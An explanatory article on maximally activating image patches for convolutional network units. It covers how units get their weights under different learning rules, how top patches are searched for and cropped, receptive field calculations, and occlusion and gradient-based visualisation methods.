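# Maximally activating image patches: what they show about convolutional units trained in different ways

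## What is a convolutional unit, and how can it be trained?

A maximally activating image patch, or top patch, is a small region of an image that makes one unit of a neural network respond more strongly than nearly every other region in a given collection. Researchers gather a handful of top patches for a unit and look for what they have in common, such as dog faces or wire mesh. They have used the method mostly on convolutional networks, the models that dominated computer vision through the 2010s, and they often take the result as a picture of what the unit has learned. Some also use it to characterise networks that learned in unusual ways. Judging that use requires knowing what a unit is and how it gets its weights.

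### Filters, channels and feature maps

A convolutional layer uses a filter (or kernel), which is a small grid of numbers called weights. Dumoulin and Visin (2016) explain in *A guide to convolution arithmetic for deep learning* that the filter slides across the image, and at each location the computer multiplies every weight by the pixel beneath it and adds up the products. For example, a 3 × 3 filter might have −1 down its left column, 0 down the middle and +1 down the right. Suppose it is applied to a 5 × 5 greyscale image whose first three columns are black (0) and whose last two are white (1). The filter fits in three positions across and three down, so the output is a 3 × 3 grid. In the leftmost positions, the filter covers only black pixels and the sum is 0. In the others, its right column covers white pixels while its left column still covers black ones, so the sum is 3. Each row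 of the output is therefore 0, 3, 3. This filter detects vertical edges where the image changes from dark to light, going left to right, and the output grid, called a feature map, shows where those edges are.

A colour image consists of three grids, called channels, one each for red, green and blue. A filter for colour images has a separate slice of weights for each channel, and the computer adds the three results to get a single feature map. A layer has many filters, and their feature maps are the layer's output channels, which the next layer takes as input. A unit is one of these output channels, produced by one filter with the same weights at every position. Many papers call it a neuron. Its activation is the number it outputs at one position for one image.

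Two operations usually follow. The rectified linear function, or ReLU, replaces every negative number with zero, so the edge filter above gives 0 rather than −3 for an edge that runs from light to dark. Max pooling then keeps only the largest number in each small neighbourhood of the feature map, which shrinks the map and makes the output less sensitive to small shifts of the image.

In *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, Zeiler and Fergus (2013) studied a network that takes a colour image of 224 × 224 pixels as input. The first layer applies 96 filters of 7 × 7 pixels, moving each one two pixels at a time, and produces 96 feature maps of 55 × 55 after ReLU and pooling. Four more convolutional layers do much the same, leaving 256 maps of 6 × 6. A few fully connected layers then turn these maps into a probability for each class of object. The region of the image that can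 affect a single activation grows with each convolutional layer.

A first-layer filter in this network has 7 × 7 × 3 = 147 weights, the same format as a tiny colour photograph, so we can print it as one. In *An Overview of Early Vision in InceptionV1*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) report that the first layer of every vision model they had examined consists mostly of Gabor filters, which look like short stripes and respond to edges at one orientation, and detectors of colour contrast. A second-layer filter can't be printed directly in this way, because it has 96 input channels instead of three, and they don't correspond to colours. A large weight on one of these channels is informative only if we already know what excites that channel. In *Visualizing Weights*, Voss, Cammarata and colleagues (2021) reduce a deep filter's many input channels to three so that they can print it. The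 result shows that the weights have spatial structure, but by their own account not much about what those weights do in the larger model.

To study deeper units, Zeiler and Fergus therefore looked at inputs instead of weights. They searched a set of photographs for a unit's nine strongest activations and displayed the patch that produced each one. This method works at any depth and requires no knowledge of the layers between the image and the unit.

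### Five ways to arrive at a set of weights

In supervised end-to-end backpropagation, the network receives labelled images (1.3 million in a thousand classes for Zeiler and Fergus) and outputs a probability for each class. A loss function measures the mismatch between these probabilities and the correct label as a single number. Backpropagation works backwards through the layers to calculate how a small change in each weight would alter the loss. Training then adjusts every weight, including those in the first layer's filters, slightly in the direction that lowers the loss.

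Self-supervised end-to-end backpropagation works the same way, but takes its target from the images instead of from labels. In Barlow Twins, a common scheme, the computer makes two randomly altered copies of a picture. The loss is low when the network's outputs for the two copies agree and its output channels do not duplicate one another. Contrastive schemes train the network to match pieces that belong together, such as neighbouring regions of one photograph, and to keep unrelated pieces apart.

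Greedy training limits how far the error is propagated back through a network. Mansur and Zylberberg (2026), in *Increasing Width Allows Greedy Layer-wise Training to Rival End-to-End Backpropagation*, train the first layer on its own loss, freeze it, train the second layer on its outputs, and repeat this for each later layer. No layer receives information about the errors of later ones. Greedy training can also be applied to blocks of layers. Löwe, O'Connor and Veeling (2019), in *Putting An End to End-to-End*, divide a 50-layer network into three blocks and use ordinary backpropagation within each block.

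Hebbian learning changes a weight according to the activity of the two neurons it connects, without using an error signal. In the simplest form, the change is η·x·y, where x is the activity of the sending neuron, y is the activity of the receiving neuron, and η is a small step size. On its own, this rule lets weights grow without limit and drives all units of a layer towards the same pattern, so practical versions bound the weights and add competition, in which strongly active neurons suppress weaker ones. Some also multiply the change by a broadcast factor, which *Local plasticity rules can learn deep representations using self-supervised contrastive predictions* (Illing, Ventura and colleagues, 2020) defines as a signal identical for large groups of neurons, such as one that marks a sudden shift of gaze.

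The fifth case is an untrained network. Researchers leave its weights at their random starting values and use it as a control, because convolution, ReLU and pooling transform an image whatever the weights are.

### Why do without backpropagation?

Much of the interest comes from neuroscience. Suppose that the last layer of a network computes its output as y = Wh, where h is the activity of the layer below and W is the matrix of weights, and let e be the difference between the desired output and the actual one. Lillicrap, Cownden and colleagues (2014), in *Random feedback weights support learning in deep neural networks*, point out that backpropagation then sends the lower layer Wᵀe, the error multiplied by the transpose of the forward weights. Each neuron's error signal therefore depends on the same weights through which it contributed to the error. A computer can easily transpose a matrix,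 but a synapse carries signals only one way, so a brain would need separate feedback connections that exactly copy the forward weights and track every change in them. This is the weight transport problem, which goes back to work by Stephen Grossberg in 1987.

Von Hünerbein, Benitez and colleagues (2026) raise another objection in *Dendritic structure enables powerful plasticity*. The error becomes available only after activity has crossed the whole network, when the neurons may already be responding to something else. Cortical neurons also communicate in spikes, and a spike has no well-defined derivative for backpropagation to use, which *The Forward-Backward Disconnect* (2026) lists as a standard complaint.

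Lillicrap and colleagues avoided weight transport by replacing Wᵀ with a fixed random matrix. Their network still learned to recognise handwritten digits, with 2.1% errors against 2.4% for backpropagation, because the forward weights gradually came into line with the random feedback. But this method, feedback alignment, "notoriously fails" to train convolutional networks, according to *Align, then memorise* (2020). For *Hebbian Deep Learning Without Feedback* (2022), Journé, Garcia Rodriguez and colleagues compiled results that include a variant which sends the output error straight to every layer through random weights. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, this variant reached 70.5% accuracy, compared with 71.5% when the convolutional layers were left untrained. Training the filters had therefore gained nothing, which the 70.5% figure alone would not have shown.

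The other motives are practical and concern memory and hardware. Backpropagation has to keep every layer's activations in memory until the error returns. Löwe and colleagues measured 7.0 gigabytes of memory use when they trained their three blocks together and 2.5 gigabytes when they trained the first block by itself. Neuromorphic chips save energy by computing in the same devices that store the weights, and Journé and colleagues note that transposing stored weights on such a chip requires extra circuitry and power.

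Methods described as "local" vary widely, though. Illing and colleagues object that the block-wise method of Löwe and colleagues still backpropagates inside each block and relies on stored counterexamples, and that neither is plausible for a synapse. Even a purely Hebbian convolutional network applies the same weights at every position of the image, which Journé and colleagues concede is not literally biologically plausible.

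### Data, objective and update rule

A training regime has at least three ingredients: the images, the objective (what the training rewards) and the update rule (how each weight changes in response). They tend to change together. The results of Löwe and colleagues on STL-10, a dataset with few labelled photographs and many unlabelled ones, show why this matters:

| Objective | End-to-end | Greedy, by block |
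|---|---|---|
| Supervised | 71.4% | 65.2% |
| Self-supervised | 80.5% | 81.9% |

The networks in each row differ only in how far the error travels. Cutting its path short lowers accuracy by about six points under the supervised objective, but under the self-supervised one the difference is within the variation between runs. The networks in each column differ in both objective and training data, because the self-supervised networks also learned from the unlabelled photographs. The top-left and bottom-right cells, which a headline about "greedy versus standard training" would compare, differ in all three ways.

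Careful experiments can separate the effects of different training choices. *Mouse visual cortex as a limited resource system* examines why a network with a contrastive objective matched recordings from mouse brains better than a supervised one. Contrastive training comes with heavier random alteration of the images, such as colour changes and conversion to grey, so the study included a third network trained with labels and the heavier alterations. The alterations alone did not produce the better match. Mansur and Zylberberg come close to isolating the effect of the update rule, because their greedy and end-to-end networks share architecture, images, loss and total training time. However, they chose the learning rate and other settings to suit end-to-end training, and each layer of a greedy four-layer network gets 250 passes through the data, while each layer of its end-to-end counterpart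 gets 1,000.

This kind of control is difficult with Hebbian learning, which has no explicit loss to hold fixed while changing the update rule. Switching to it therefore changes the objective too. Journé and colleagues also trained their networks on only one pass through the images before adding the final classifier, and used different activation functions from the usual ReLU. If their units look unusual, any of these differences could be the reason.

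### Measuring a layer, looking at a unit

For the self-supervised networks, the accuracies in the table above come from a linear probe, a tool that Alain and Bengio (2016) introduced in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*. They freeze a network and train a simple classifier, softmax(Wh + b), on the activations h of one layer. The classifier computes a weighted sum of the activations for each class and converts the sums into probabilities. Training changes only W and b. They compare the probe to a thermometer that can be inserted at any depth.

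A probe measures what is easy to read out of a layer, not how much information the layer contains. Later layers can't add information about the image, but they can make existing information easier to read out. When Alain and Bengio probed ResNet-50, a network trained on the thousand ImageNet classes, the error fell from 99% on the raw pixels to 31% at the last block. Even in an untrained network for handwritten digits, random features reduced the probe's error from 8% to 2%. A good probe score is therefore evidence of learning only to the extent that it beats the score of the same architecture with random weights. Löwe and colleagues found a large difference, with 81.9% for the trained network and 27.0% for the random one.

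Because the probe uses all the channels of a layer at once, it can succeed even if no single channel responds to anything a person could name. Top patches concern only one channel and yield no score. How the two kinds of evidence relate is an open question, as is whether top patches can support the conclusions people draw from them, such as whether two networks learn differently. A visible difference between two networks' patches might come from the images or the objective rather than the update rule. Patches that look alike might come from similar units, or from units whose differences lie in the thousands of weaker responses that a row of nine leaves out.

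## How are the patches that most activate a unit found?

To find a unit's top patches, the computer runs every image in a chosen collection, called the search set, through the network. This takes only a forward pass, without gradients or labels, so the same search works however the network got its weights.

### The search, step by step

For one unit, the procedure is:

1. Run each image in the search set through the network, up to the unit's layer.
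2. Record the unit's activation at every position. This gives one feature map per image.
3. Find the largest activation in each map and note its position.
4. Rank the images by that number and keep the top k.
5. Remove near-duplicates and move the next candidates up.
6. Work out which pixels could have affected the activation at each winning position, and crop the image to them.

Let a(xₙ, i, j) be the unit's activation at row i and column j of its feature map for the nth image. The strongest patch then comes from

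(n\*, i\*, j\*) = argmax a(xₙ, i, j), over all n, i and j

where argmax returns the place at which the maximum occurs, not its value. The remaining patches come from the next-largest values. Since a forward pass computes the activations of all units anyway, one run through the search set is enough for the whole network.

We can do the search by hand in a small example. The search set is a single 4 × 4 image of a vertical bar that is dim at the top and bright at the bottom. The 2 × 2 filter detects edges where the image goes from dark to light.

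```
image        filter       feature map

0 2 2 0      -1 +1         4   0   -4
0 2 2 0      -1 +1         7   0   -7
0 5 5 0                   10   0  -10
0 5 5 0
```

At the top left, the filter covers a 0 and a 2 in each of two rows, so the sum is 2 + 2 = 4. The right side of the bar goes from light to dark and gives negative numbers. The largest activation is 10, in the third row and first column of the map. That position covers rows 3–4 and columns 1–2 of the image, so the patch that most activates the unit is the bright part of the bar's left edge.

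The next-largest activation is 7, one row higher, and its patch shares two of its four pixels with the strongest patch. A figure that included both would show the same edge twice. The standard remedy is non-maximum suppression, which keeps the strongest patch, discards any weaker patch that overlaps it too much, and repeats with whatever is left. The usual measure of overlap is the number of pixels the two patches share, divided by the number that at least one of them covers. Here that is 2/6, or about 0.33. With a threshold of 0.3, the patch for the 7 is discarded, and the second patch kept is the one for the 4 at the top, which doesn't overlap the strongest patch.

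### Ranking ten million regions

Girshick, Donahue and colleagues (2013) described the method in *Rich feature hierarchies for accurate object detection and semantic segmentation*, their paper on R-CNN, a system that finds objects in photographs. An existing algorithm first proposes about 2,000 rectangular regions per photograph that might contain an object. R-CNN then stretches each region to 227 × 227 pixels, whatever its shape, and passes it through a convolutional network.

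"Rich feature hierarchies for accurate object detection and semantic segmentation" uses a unit in the last pooling layer as if it were an object detector, to find out what the unit has learned. It computes the unit's activation on about 10 million regions from the test photographs of PASCAL VOC 2007, a detection dataset with 20 object classes. It then sorts the regions from highest to lowest activation, applies non-maximum suppression and displays the top 16, with the activation printed on each. An appendix shows the top 24 for more units.

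Unlike the steps above, this search keeps the position in the feature map fixed and varies the image region. The regions come in many sizes and are all resized to 227 × 227, so the search covers scale as well as location. A small face in the background can activate the unit as strongly as a large one in the foreground. Running each photograph through the network once, at one size, would find a face only if it happened to be about the size that strongly activates the unit.

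Girshick and colleagues chose not to average the regions, because they wanted to see the different kinds of input that excite a unit. One unit responded to both dog faces and arrays of dots, and an average of the two would probably have looked like neither.

Zeiler and Fergus published their figures at about the same time, and cited earlier work by Donahue and colleagues that picked out strongly activating patches in a dataset. They showed nine activations per unit, instead of only the strongest, to reveal how much an input can vary and still excite the unit. They used a method called deconvolution to reconstruct the structures in each patch that drove the response, and put each reconstruction beside its patch.

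Another of their figures shows the problem with using a single image. It follows units through training and displays only the strongest activation at each stage. The pictures sometimes change abruptly, which Zeiler and Fergus attribute to the strongest activation coming from a different image. If two images are nearly tied, a tiny change in the weights is enough to swap their order, and the unit will seem to have suddenly learned something new.

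### From a position to a patch of pixels

The last step of the search requires the theoretical receptive field, which is all the input pixels that can affect the unit at one position. *Computing Receptive Fields of Convolutional Neural Networks* (Araujo, Norris and Sim, 2019) shows how to calculate the field's width from the width k of each layer's filter or pooling window and its stride s, the number of positions the window moves at a time.

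Let R be the width of the field in pixels, and let S be the distance in pixels between the fields of neighbouring positions. In the image itself, both are 1. Going up through the network, each layer changes them as follows:

new R = R + (k − 1) · S

new S = S · s

A window of width k covers k neighbouring positions in the layer below. One of them contributes its whole receptive field, which is R pixels wide, and each of the other k − 1 extends it by S pixels. ReLU works on one position at a time, so it changes neither R nor S.

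The encoder of Illing and colleagues, for example, has six convolutional layers with 3 × 3 filters and a stride of 1, with 2 × 2 max pooling at a stride of 2 after layers 2, 4, 5 and 6.

| Operation | Field width R | Spacing S |
|---|---|---|
| Layer 1 | 3 | 1 |
| Layer 2 | 5 | 1 |
| Pooling | 6 | 2 |
| Layer 3 | 10 | 2 |
| Layer 4 | 14 | 2 |
| Pooling | 16 | 4 |
| Layer 5 | 24 | 4 |
| Pooling | 28 | 8 |
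| Layer 6 | 44 | 8 |
| Pooling | 52 | 16 |

For example, the calculation for layer 3 is 6 + (3 − 1) · 2 = 10. The numbers can be checked against a 16-layer network called VGG, whose first seven operations are the same as this encoder's. *Visualizing and Comparing Convolutional Neural Networks* (Yu, Yang and colleagues, 2014) lists the receptive field sizes for those operations as 3, 5, 6, 10, 14, 16 and 24.

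Small details of an architecture can change the calculated size of the receptive field. For the last pooling layer of AlexNet, a convolutional network from 2012, Yu and colleagues give a field of 167 pixels, while Araujo and colleagues give 195. The formula yields 167 if the pooling windows are two positions wide and 195 if they are three wide. Using 167 for a network with the wider windows would make the patch 28 pixels too narrow, leaving out pixels that could have contributed to the response.

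To crop a patch, we also need to know where the field lies. If we count positions and pixels from zero, the field of position u starts at pixel u · S − P and is R pixels wide, where P is the total padding. (Padding is a border, usually of zeros, that many layers add around their input so that the filter can be centred on the edge.) Araujo and colleagues list R = 195, S = 32 and P = 64 for AlexNet. Girshick and colleagues used this design with 227-pixel inputs, which gives a 6 × 6 map. Position 2 covers pixels 0 to 194, all inside the image. Position 0 covers pixels −64 to 130, but the first 64 fall outside the image, so a patch from the corner of the map is only 131 × 131 pixels, less than half the area of a patch from the middle.

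In later networks, the theoretical receptive field is wider than the image. It is 483 pixels wide at the end of ResNet-50 and 3,039 in Inception-ResNet-v2, although these networks usually receive images only 224 or 299 pixels wide. Cropping to this field therefore returns most or all of the photograph. *Understanding the Effective Receptive Field in Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (Luo, Li and colleagues, 2016) showed that the pixels that appreciably affect a unit occupy only a fraction of the field, so a correct crop can still contain a lot of irrelevant scenery.

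### When the field is larger than the input

The encoder of Illing and colleagues processes photographs only as separate tiles. Following Löwe and colleagues, they cut each training image into tiles of 16 × 16 pixels, overlapping by 8, to restrict the receptive fields. Layers 5 and 6 have receptive fields of 24 and 44 pixels, which extend past the edges of the tile into padding. The padding is unavoidable because without it, the feature map would shrink to a single number by the second pooling step, leaving layer 5 with too little input for a 3 × 3 filter.

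If each convolution adds the usual one position of padding on every side, layer 6 has a 2 × 2 map and layer 5 has a 4 × 4 map. Each of the four positions in layer 6 covers the entire tile. In layer 5, the middle four positions cover the entire tile, and the others miss a strip two pixels wide along one or two sides. For these layers, the search can identify the tile that activated a unit most, but it can't narrow the response down to a part of the tile.

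The tiles also limit what a figure can show. STL-10 photographs are 96 pixels wide, so a 16-pixel tile spans a sixth of the width. Illing and colleagues report that units in their last layer respond to parts of objects, such as a wheel touching the road, while Zeiler and Fergus found whole objects in their fifth layer, including keyboards and dogs. An encoder that receives 16-pixel tiles could not produce patches of whole objects under any learning rule, unless the objects were tiny, so this difference need not come from the learning rule.

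In layer 1 the mismatch is reversed, because an activation depends on only 9 of the tile's 256 pixels. Illing and colleagues draw red boxes around the patches that best activate each unit, and since they also call the tiles patches, the boxes presumably mark whole tiles. They describe the layer-1 patches as gratings or uniform areas. But no single activation of a 3 × 3 filter can depend on a grating that fills a tile. They do not specify in the caption how they ranked the tiles. If they used the average activation, a grating could win because it has edges at many positions. If they used the maximum, one sharp edge would be enough, and the rest of the grating would be there by chance.

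Receptive fields widen with depth because of the architecture, so an untrained copy of the encoder has exactly the same fields. The patches could therefore become somewhat more complex from layer 1 to layer 6 without any learning.

### Choices that change the picture

Two researchers can find quite different top patches for the same unit, most obviously because they searched different images. A unit that responds to keyboards will seem to respond to something else if the collection contains no keyboards. The number of images also matters. Xiao and Kreiman (2019), in *Gradient-free activation maximization for identifying effective stimuli*, took units from several networks and found each one's strongest activation among all 1,431,167 images of ImageNet. They estimated that the best activation in a sample of 100 to 10,000 images, the range typical of experiments on real neurons, would be well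 below that maximum. They conclude that such experiments probably miss the stimuli a neuron responds to most.

It also matters whether the network trained on the images in the search set. Zeiler and Fergus searched ImageNet's validation images for their main figure and its training images for the figure showing units over time. Girshick and colleagues searched held-out photographs. They also checked for overlap with the ImageNet data used to pretrain the network, and found near-duplicates of 38 of the 4,952 test photographs (less than 1%).

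Researchers also choose how to turn a feature map into a single score for the image. The steps above use the maximum, but some researchers average over all positions. Suppose we add a second image to the hand-worked example, with narrow stripes, so that every row is 0, 3, 0, 3. The filter gives 6, −6, 6 in each row of the map.

| Score | Bar | Stripes |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 10 | 6 |
| Average before ReLU | 0 | 2 |
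| Average after ReLU | 2.3 | 4 |

The bar ranks highest by the maximum because it contains the sharpest edge, but the stripes rank highest by either average because they contain more edges. Averaging therefore favours textures and large objects, while taking the maximum favours a single strong instance, however small.

Averaging a unit's activation over patches and taking its maximum are both in current use, sometimes in the same paper. In *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues (2026) studied sparse autoencoders, small networks trained to re-express a larger network's activations as a longer list of features, with only a few active at a time. To interpret a feature, they picked the ten images with the highest average activation over all patches. For other measures that need one value per image, they used the maximum.

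The table also shows that ReLU can alter the averages. Before ReLU, the two sides of the bar cancel exactly, so its score is zero. ReLU makes no difference to the maximum as long as the largest activation is positive. But some units are "dead" and output zero for every image. After ReLU, all the images tie for these units, and the top nine are just the first nine in the list. The images can still be ranked by their values before ReLU, but those differences never reach the next layer.

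The number of patches, k, determines how much of a unit's behaviour the figure covers, which is always a very small part. The 16 regions that Girshick and colleagues show for each unit are about one in every 625,000 they searched. Löwe and colleagues show four patches per unit. Raising k makes the figure less dependent on individual photographs, but the figure still covers only the top of the ranking. *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization* (2020), which tested human observers, instead used several batches of strongly activating images for each unit and gave different observers different batches. This reduced the dependence on single images but made the results vary more.

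Researchers also have to decide how many patches one image may contribute. Without a limit, one photograph of a wire fence can fill all nine places for a unit that responds to mesh, even after non-maximum suppression, because the fence contains many separate pieces of mesh. A limit of one patch per image gives a more varied row, but it doesn't help when the search set contains several shots of the same scene, since these count as different images.

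Finally, researchers have to choose which units to show. Zeiler and Fergus and Illing and colleagues picked theirs at random. Girshick and colleagues show six of 256 in their main figure, selected to be a representative sample. Relying on judgement in this way leaves a lot of room for bias. If only 20 of the 256 units had patches with an obvious common theme, an author could still fill a figure with six of them, but six units drawn at random would all come from those 20 only about once in ten million draws. In the 2020 study with human observers, the experimenters tested four randomly chosen units and one hand-picked unit in each of nine layers, and marked the hand-picked ones in their list.

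## Which part of a patch is the unit responding to?

The nine top patches for one fifth-layer unit in Zeiler and Fergus's network have almost nothing in common. But when Zeiler and Fergus projected the nine activations back onto the pixels, the pictures showed grass. They concluded that the unit responds to the grass in the background and not to the objects in front of it.

Nothing in a crop marks the pixels that mattered, so a reader who saw only the crops would probably have decided that the unit responds to a jumble of things. Researchers have narrowed down which pixels matter by calculating where in the receptive field influence is usually greatest, by covering parts of the image, and by tracing the activation back through the layers. They found the grass by tracing, which later turned out to be the least trustworthy of these methods.

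### Most of the influence comes from the middle

Luo and colleagues measure a pixel's influence on a unit by the derivative ∂a/∂x, the rate at which the unit's activation a changes with the pixel's value x. The unit's effective receptive field is the region where this influence isn't negligible.

Its shape follows from counting paths. Consider a single row of pixels and a stack of n convolutional layers without ReLUs. Each layer has a filter k positions wide, a stride of 1, and every weight equal to 1. Raising a pixel by 1 then raises the activation by the number of paths that lead from that pixel up to the unit. With k = 3, a path can step left, go straight up or step right at each layer. The pixel at the far left of the field has only one path, which steps right every time, while a central pixel has many. With three layers, the counts are:

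```
pixel    -3  -2  -1   0  +1  +2  +3
paths     1   3   6   7   6   3   1
```

In two dimensions, we multiply the count for the pixel's row by the count for its column. The central pixel has 49 of the 729 paths, and each corner pixel has one.

For deeper stacks, we can divide each count by the total number of paths, kⁿ. The result is the probability that n random steps, each equally likely to take any of k values, end at that pixel. By the central limit theorem, the sum of many independent steps approaches a Gaussian, or bell curve, whose variance is the sum of the variances of the steps. One step has a variance of (k² − 1)/12, so the standard deviation of the influence is

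σ = √(n(k² − 1)/12)

With n layers of k × k filters, the theoretical receptive field is n(k − 1) + 1 pixels wide. This width grows in proportion to n, while σ, the standard deviation of the influence across the field, grows in proportion to √n, so the share of the field's width that has appreciable influence shrinks as 1/√n. With 20 layers of 3 × 3 filters, the field is 41 pixels wide, and the region within two standard deviations of the centre is about 15 pixels wide, or 36% of the field's width. With 80 layers, that region is about 29 pixels wide, but the field is 161 pixels wide, so the share falls to 18%.

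Real filters also have negative weights. If the weights are random with a mean of zero, the derivative also averages zero, but its variance spreads from layer to layer just as the path counts do, so the typical size of the influence still follows a bell curve. ReLU adds only a constant factor, under the simplifying assumption that the positions it sets to zero are independent of the weights. When Luo and colleagues tested the theory on artificial networks, the effective field grew as n to the power 0.56 and its share of the theoretical field shrank as n to the power −0.43, close to the predicted 0.5 and −0.5. Larger strides widen the effective field, and skip connections, which carry signals past a layer unchanged, narrow it.

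Training also widens the effective field. In a network for labelling street scenes, units in the top convolutional layer had a theoretical field 505 pixels wide. Their effective field was about 100 pixels across before training and almost 150 afterwards, so its area roughly doubled. Patches cropped to the theoretical field would be the same size before and after training, so they would not show this difference.

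### Covering the image piece by piece

The bell curve averages over many inputs, so we can't use it to tell whether grass or a dog drove one particular activation. A more direct test is to cover part of the image and see whether the activation changes. Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2014) did this in *Object Detectors Emerge in Deep Scene CNNs*, a study best known for finding object detectors in a network trained only to classify scenes. They compared that network with one of the same design trained to classify objects.

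In "Object Detectors Emerge in Deep Scene CNNs", Zhou et al. selected the images that activated each unit most from a set of 200,000. They replaced an 11 × 11 pixel square of each image with random values and recorded how much the unit's activation changed. They repeated this across the whole image, moving the square three pixels at a time, which gave about 5,000 altered copies per image. The changes together formed a discrepancy map for that image. They then shifted each map to put the position of the unit's strongest response at the centre, and averaged the maps.

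| Layer | Theoretical width (pixels) | Measured, scene network | Measured, object network |
|---|---|---|---|
| pool1 | 19 | 17.8 | 17.9 |
| pool2 | 67 | 37.4 | 36.7 |
| conv3 | 99 | 52.1 | 51.1 |
| conv4 | 131 | 60.0 | 60.4 |
| pool5 | 195 | 72.0 | 70.3 |

In the first pooling layer, the measured field nearly fills the theoretical one. In the last, pool5, it is a little over a third as wide as the theoretical field and covers about 14% of its area. So if we crop a top patch for pool5 to the theoretical field, about 86% of the picture is usually irrelevant to the unit.

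The two networks' average field sizes differ by less than two pixels at every layer, although the networks learned different tasks from different images. Field size is therefore a poor guide to what a network has learned. Individual units vary much more, with a spread of about 20 pixels either side of the average in pool5.

Averaging the maps is a good way to measure the size of a unit's receptive field, but it loses the details of each photograph. To find out whether a unit responds to grass, we would look at the separate maps, each of which shows the parts of one photograph that affected the unit's response.

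The occluder's content and size both affect the result. Zeiler and Fergus used a plain grey square, which Zhou and colleagues replaced with random pixels. According to *A Taxonomy and Library for Visualizing Learned Features in Convolutional Neural Networks* (Grün, Rupprecht and colleagues, 2016), Zhou and colleagues made this change because convolutional networks are very sensitive to edges, and a uniform square can therefore affect the activation in unpredictable ways. If grass fills half of a patch, covering part of it with a small square of 11 × 11 pixels may barely lower the activation, and the map will understate how much the unit depends on grass. A larger square would reveal this dependence but give a coarser map.

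Zeiler and Fergus used occlusion to check their projections. In each of three photographs, the activity of the layer-5 channel with the strongest response dropped sharply when a grey square covered the region that appeared in the projection. They took this to validate their other projections too, but three photographs are little evidence for that. The same test showed that a unit and the network's final answer can depend on different parts of an image. In a photograph of a car, the strongest channel responded to text on the car, but the classifier was most sensitive to the wheel.

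### Three ways back through a ReLU

Occlusion takes thousands of forward passes per image. Tracing takes one forward pass and one backward pass, and gives a picture at full resolution.

The deconvolutional network, or deconvnet, that Zeiler and Fergus used for their projections runs the layers in reverse. It starts at the unit's layer, with every activation set to zero except the one of interest, and repeats three operations until it reaches the pixels:

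1. **Unpooling.** Nothing can reverse max pooling exactly, but during the forward pass, the computer records where each maximum was. These records, called switches, determine where each value goes on the way down, and all other positions get zero.
2. **Rectification.** The computer replaces negative values with zero, on the grounds that the activations it is reconstructing were never negative.
3. **Filtering.** It multiplies each value by the filter's weights and adds the products to the positions that the filter covered on the way up. This is the same as applying the transposed filter.

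*Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman, 2013) instead used the plain gradient, the derivative of the output with respect to every pixel. It showed that the gradient treats convolution and max pooling exactly as the deconvnet does, and differs only at the ReLUs. *Striving for Simplicity* (Springenberg, Dosovitskiy and colleagues, 2014) combined the two ReLU rules in a method called guided backpropagation.

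Suppose that a ReLU layer has four positions, A to D:

| | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value entering the ReLU on the way up | 2 | −1 | 3 | −2 |
| Signal arriving from above on the way down | 5 | 4 | −6 | −1 |
| Plain gradient sends down | 5 | 0 | −6 | 0 |
| Deconvnet sends down | 5 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Guided backpropagation sends down | 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The plain gradient blocks the signal at B and D because the ReLU output zero there, and a slight change in its input would have made no difference. It keeps the −6 at C, where a stronger response would lower the unit's activation. The deconvnet rule depends only on the sign of the signal from above, so it lets the 4 through at B, although B contributed nothing to the activation, and discards the −6 at C. Guided backpropagation lets a signal through only where both the ReLU output and the signal from above are positive.

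Discarding negative signals makes the pictures much cleaner, but it also removes evidence of what inhibits the unit. If a unit responded to grass only when there was no sky, guided backpropagation would show the grass but not that sky suppresses the response. Only the plain gradient is a true derivative, but its pictures are usually noisy and hard to read.

Springenberg and colleagues needed a new method because their network had no max pooling, and therefore no switches. Without switches, the deconvnet can run without an image, so its pictures depend only on the weights. These pictures showed clear patterns for the first three layers but no recognisable structure for higher ones. They attribute this to higher units responding to inputs so varied that no single pattern can represent them. Their new method, guided backpropagation, gave sharp pictures for the higher layers too when applied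 to the top ten patches for each filter.

### The same picture for a different unit

If a patch contains a dog's face, a crisp outline of the same face in the projection beside it doesn't prove that the unit detects dog faces. The outline may have come from the photograph, because all of these methods reuse information from the forward pass: the switches, the ReLU masks (the record of which positions were positive), or both.

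In *Salient deconvolutional networks* (2016), Mahendran and Vedaldi tested how much the projected picture depends on the unit by keeping the switches and masks from a photograph and changing the unit. They projected the most active unit, then a random unit, then a random mixture of all the units in the layer. The pictures barely changed, particularly in deep layers, whether they used the deconvnet, the plain gradient or a method closely related to guided backpropagation.

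The switches record where the filters responded, and discarding negative signals preserves the direction of each edge, from dark to light or light to dark. Together, these are enough to redraw much of the image. The resulting picture still seems right for the unit because the researcher chose the photograph for exciting that unit.

This objection is weaker for the grass example than for most. If the projections had simply redrawn the photographs, the foreground objects should have appeared as well, but all nine projections keep the grass and drop the object. Mahendran and Vedaldi found that deconvnet pictures from very deep layers were nearly uniform across the image, with no clear preference for any object, so their finding makes the grass result hard to explain. Zeiler and Fergus's original network may also have behaved differently. Mahendran and Vedaldi could not obtain that customised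 network, and their deconvnet pictures were less sharp. A good control would be to project several other units from the same nine patches. If grass appeared in those pictures too, its presence in the original projections would not be evidence about the original unit.

### Why random filters can redraw an image

Nie, Zhang and Patel (2018), in *A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations*, proved that guided backpropagation approximately returns the input image in a network with random weights. Their proof covers a small network with one convolutional layer, and they extend the argument to deeper networks.

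Let y be a region of the image the size of one filter, written as a list of pixel values, and let w₁, w₂, … be the random filters. The picture that comes back at this region is a weighted sum of the filters,

v₁w₁ + v₂w₂ + …

where vᵢ is the signal that reaches filter i from above. Guided backpropagation includes a filter only if it responded to the region, which means that wᵢ · y is positive, and only if vᵢ is positive. Every filter in the sum therefore points at least slightly towards y. For example, if y = (1, 0), then the filters (0.8, 0.6) and (0.8, −0.6) both respond to it. Their sum is (1.6, 0), which points exactly along y. With many random filters, the parts that point away from y cancel in the same way, and what remains is a copy of the region.

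With the plain gradient, the signals vᵢ are negative as often as positive, so the filters cancel and the picture is noise. The deconvnet keeps only positive signals, but without pooling it also includes filters that did not respond. These point in all directions, so the picture is again noise. With max pooling, the switches nearly always mark positions where a filter did respond. They therefore replace the missing mask, and the deconvnet redraws the image too, though imperfectly.

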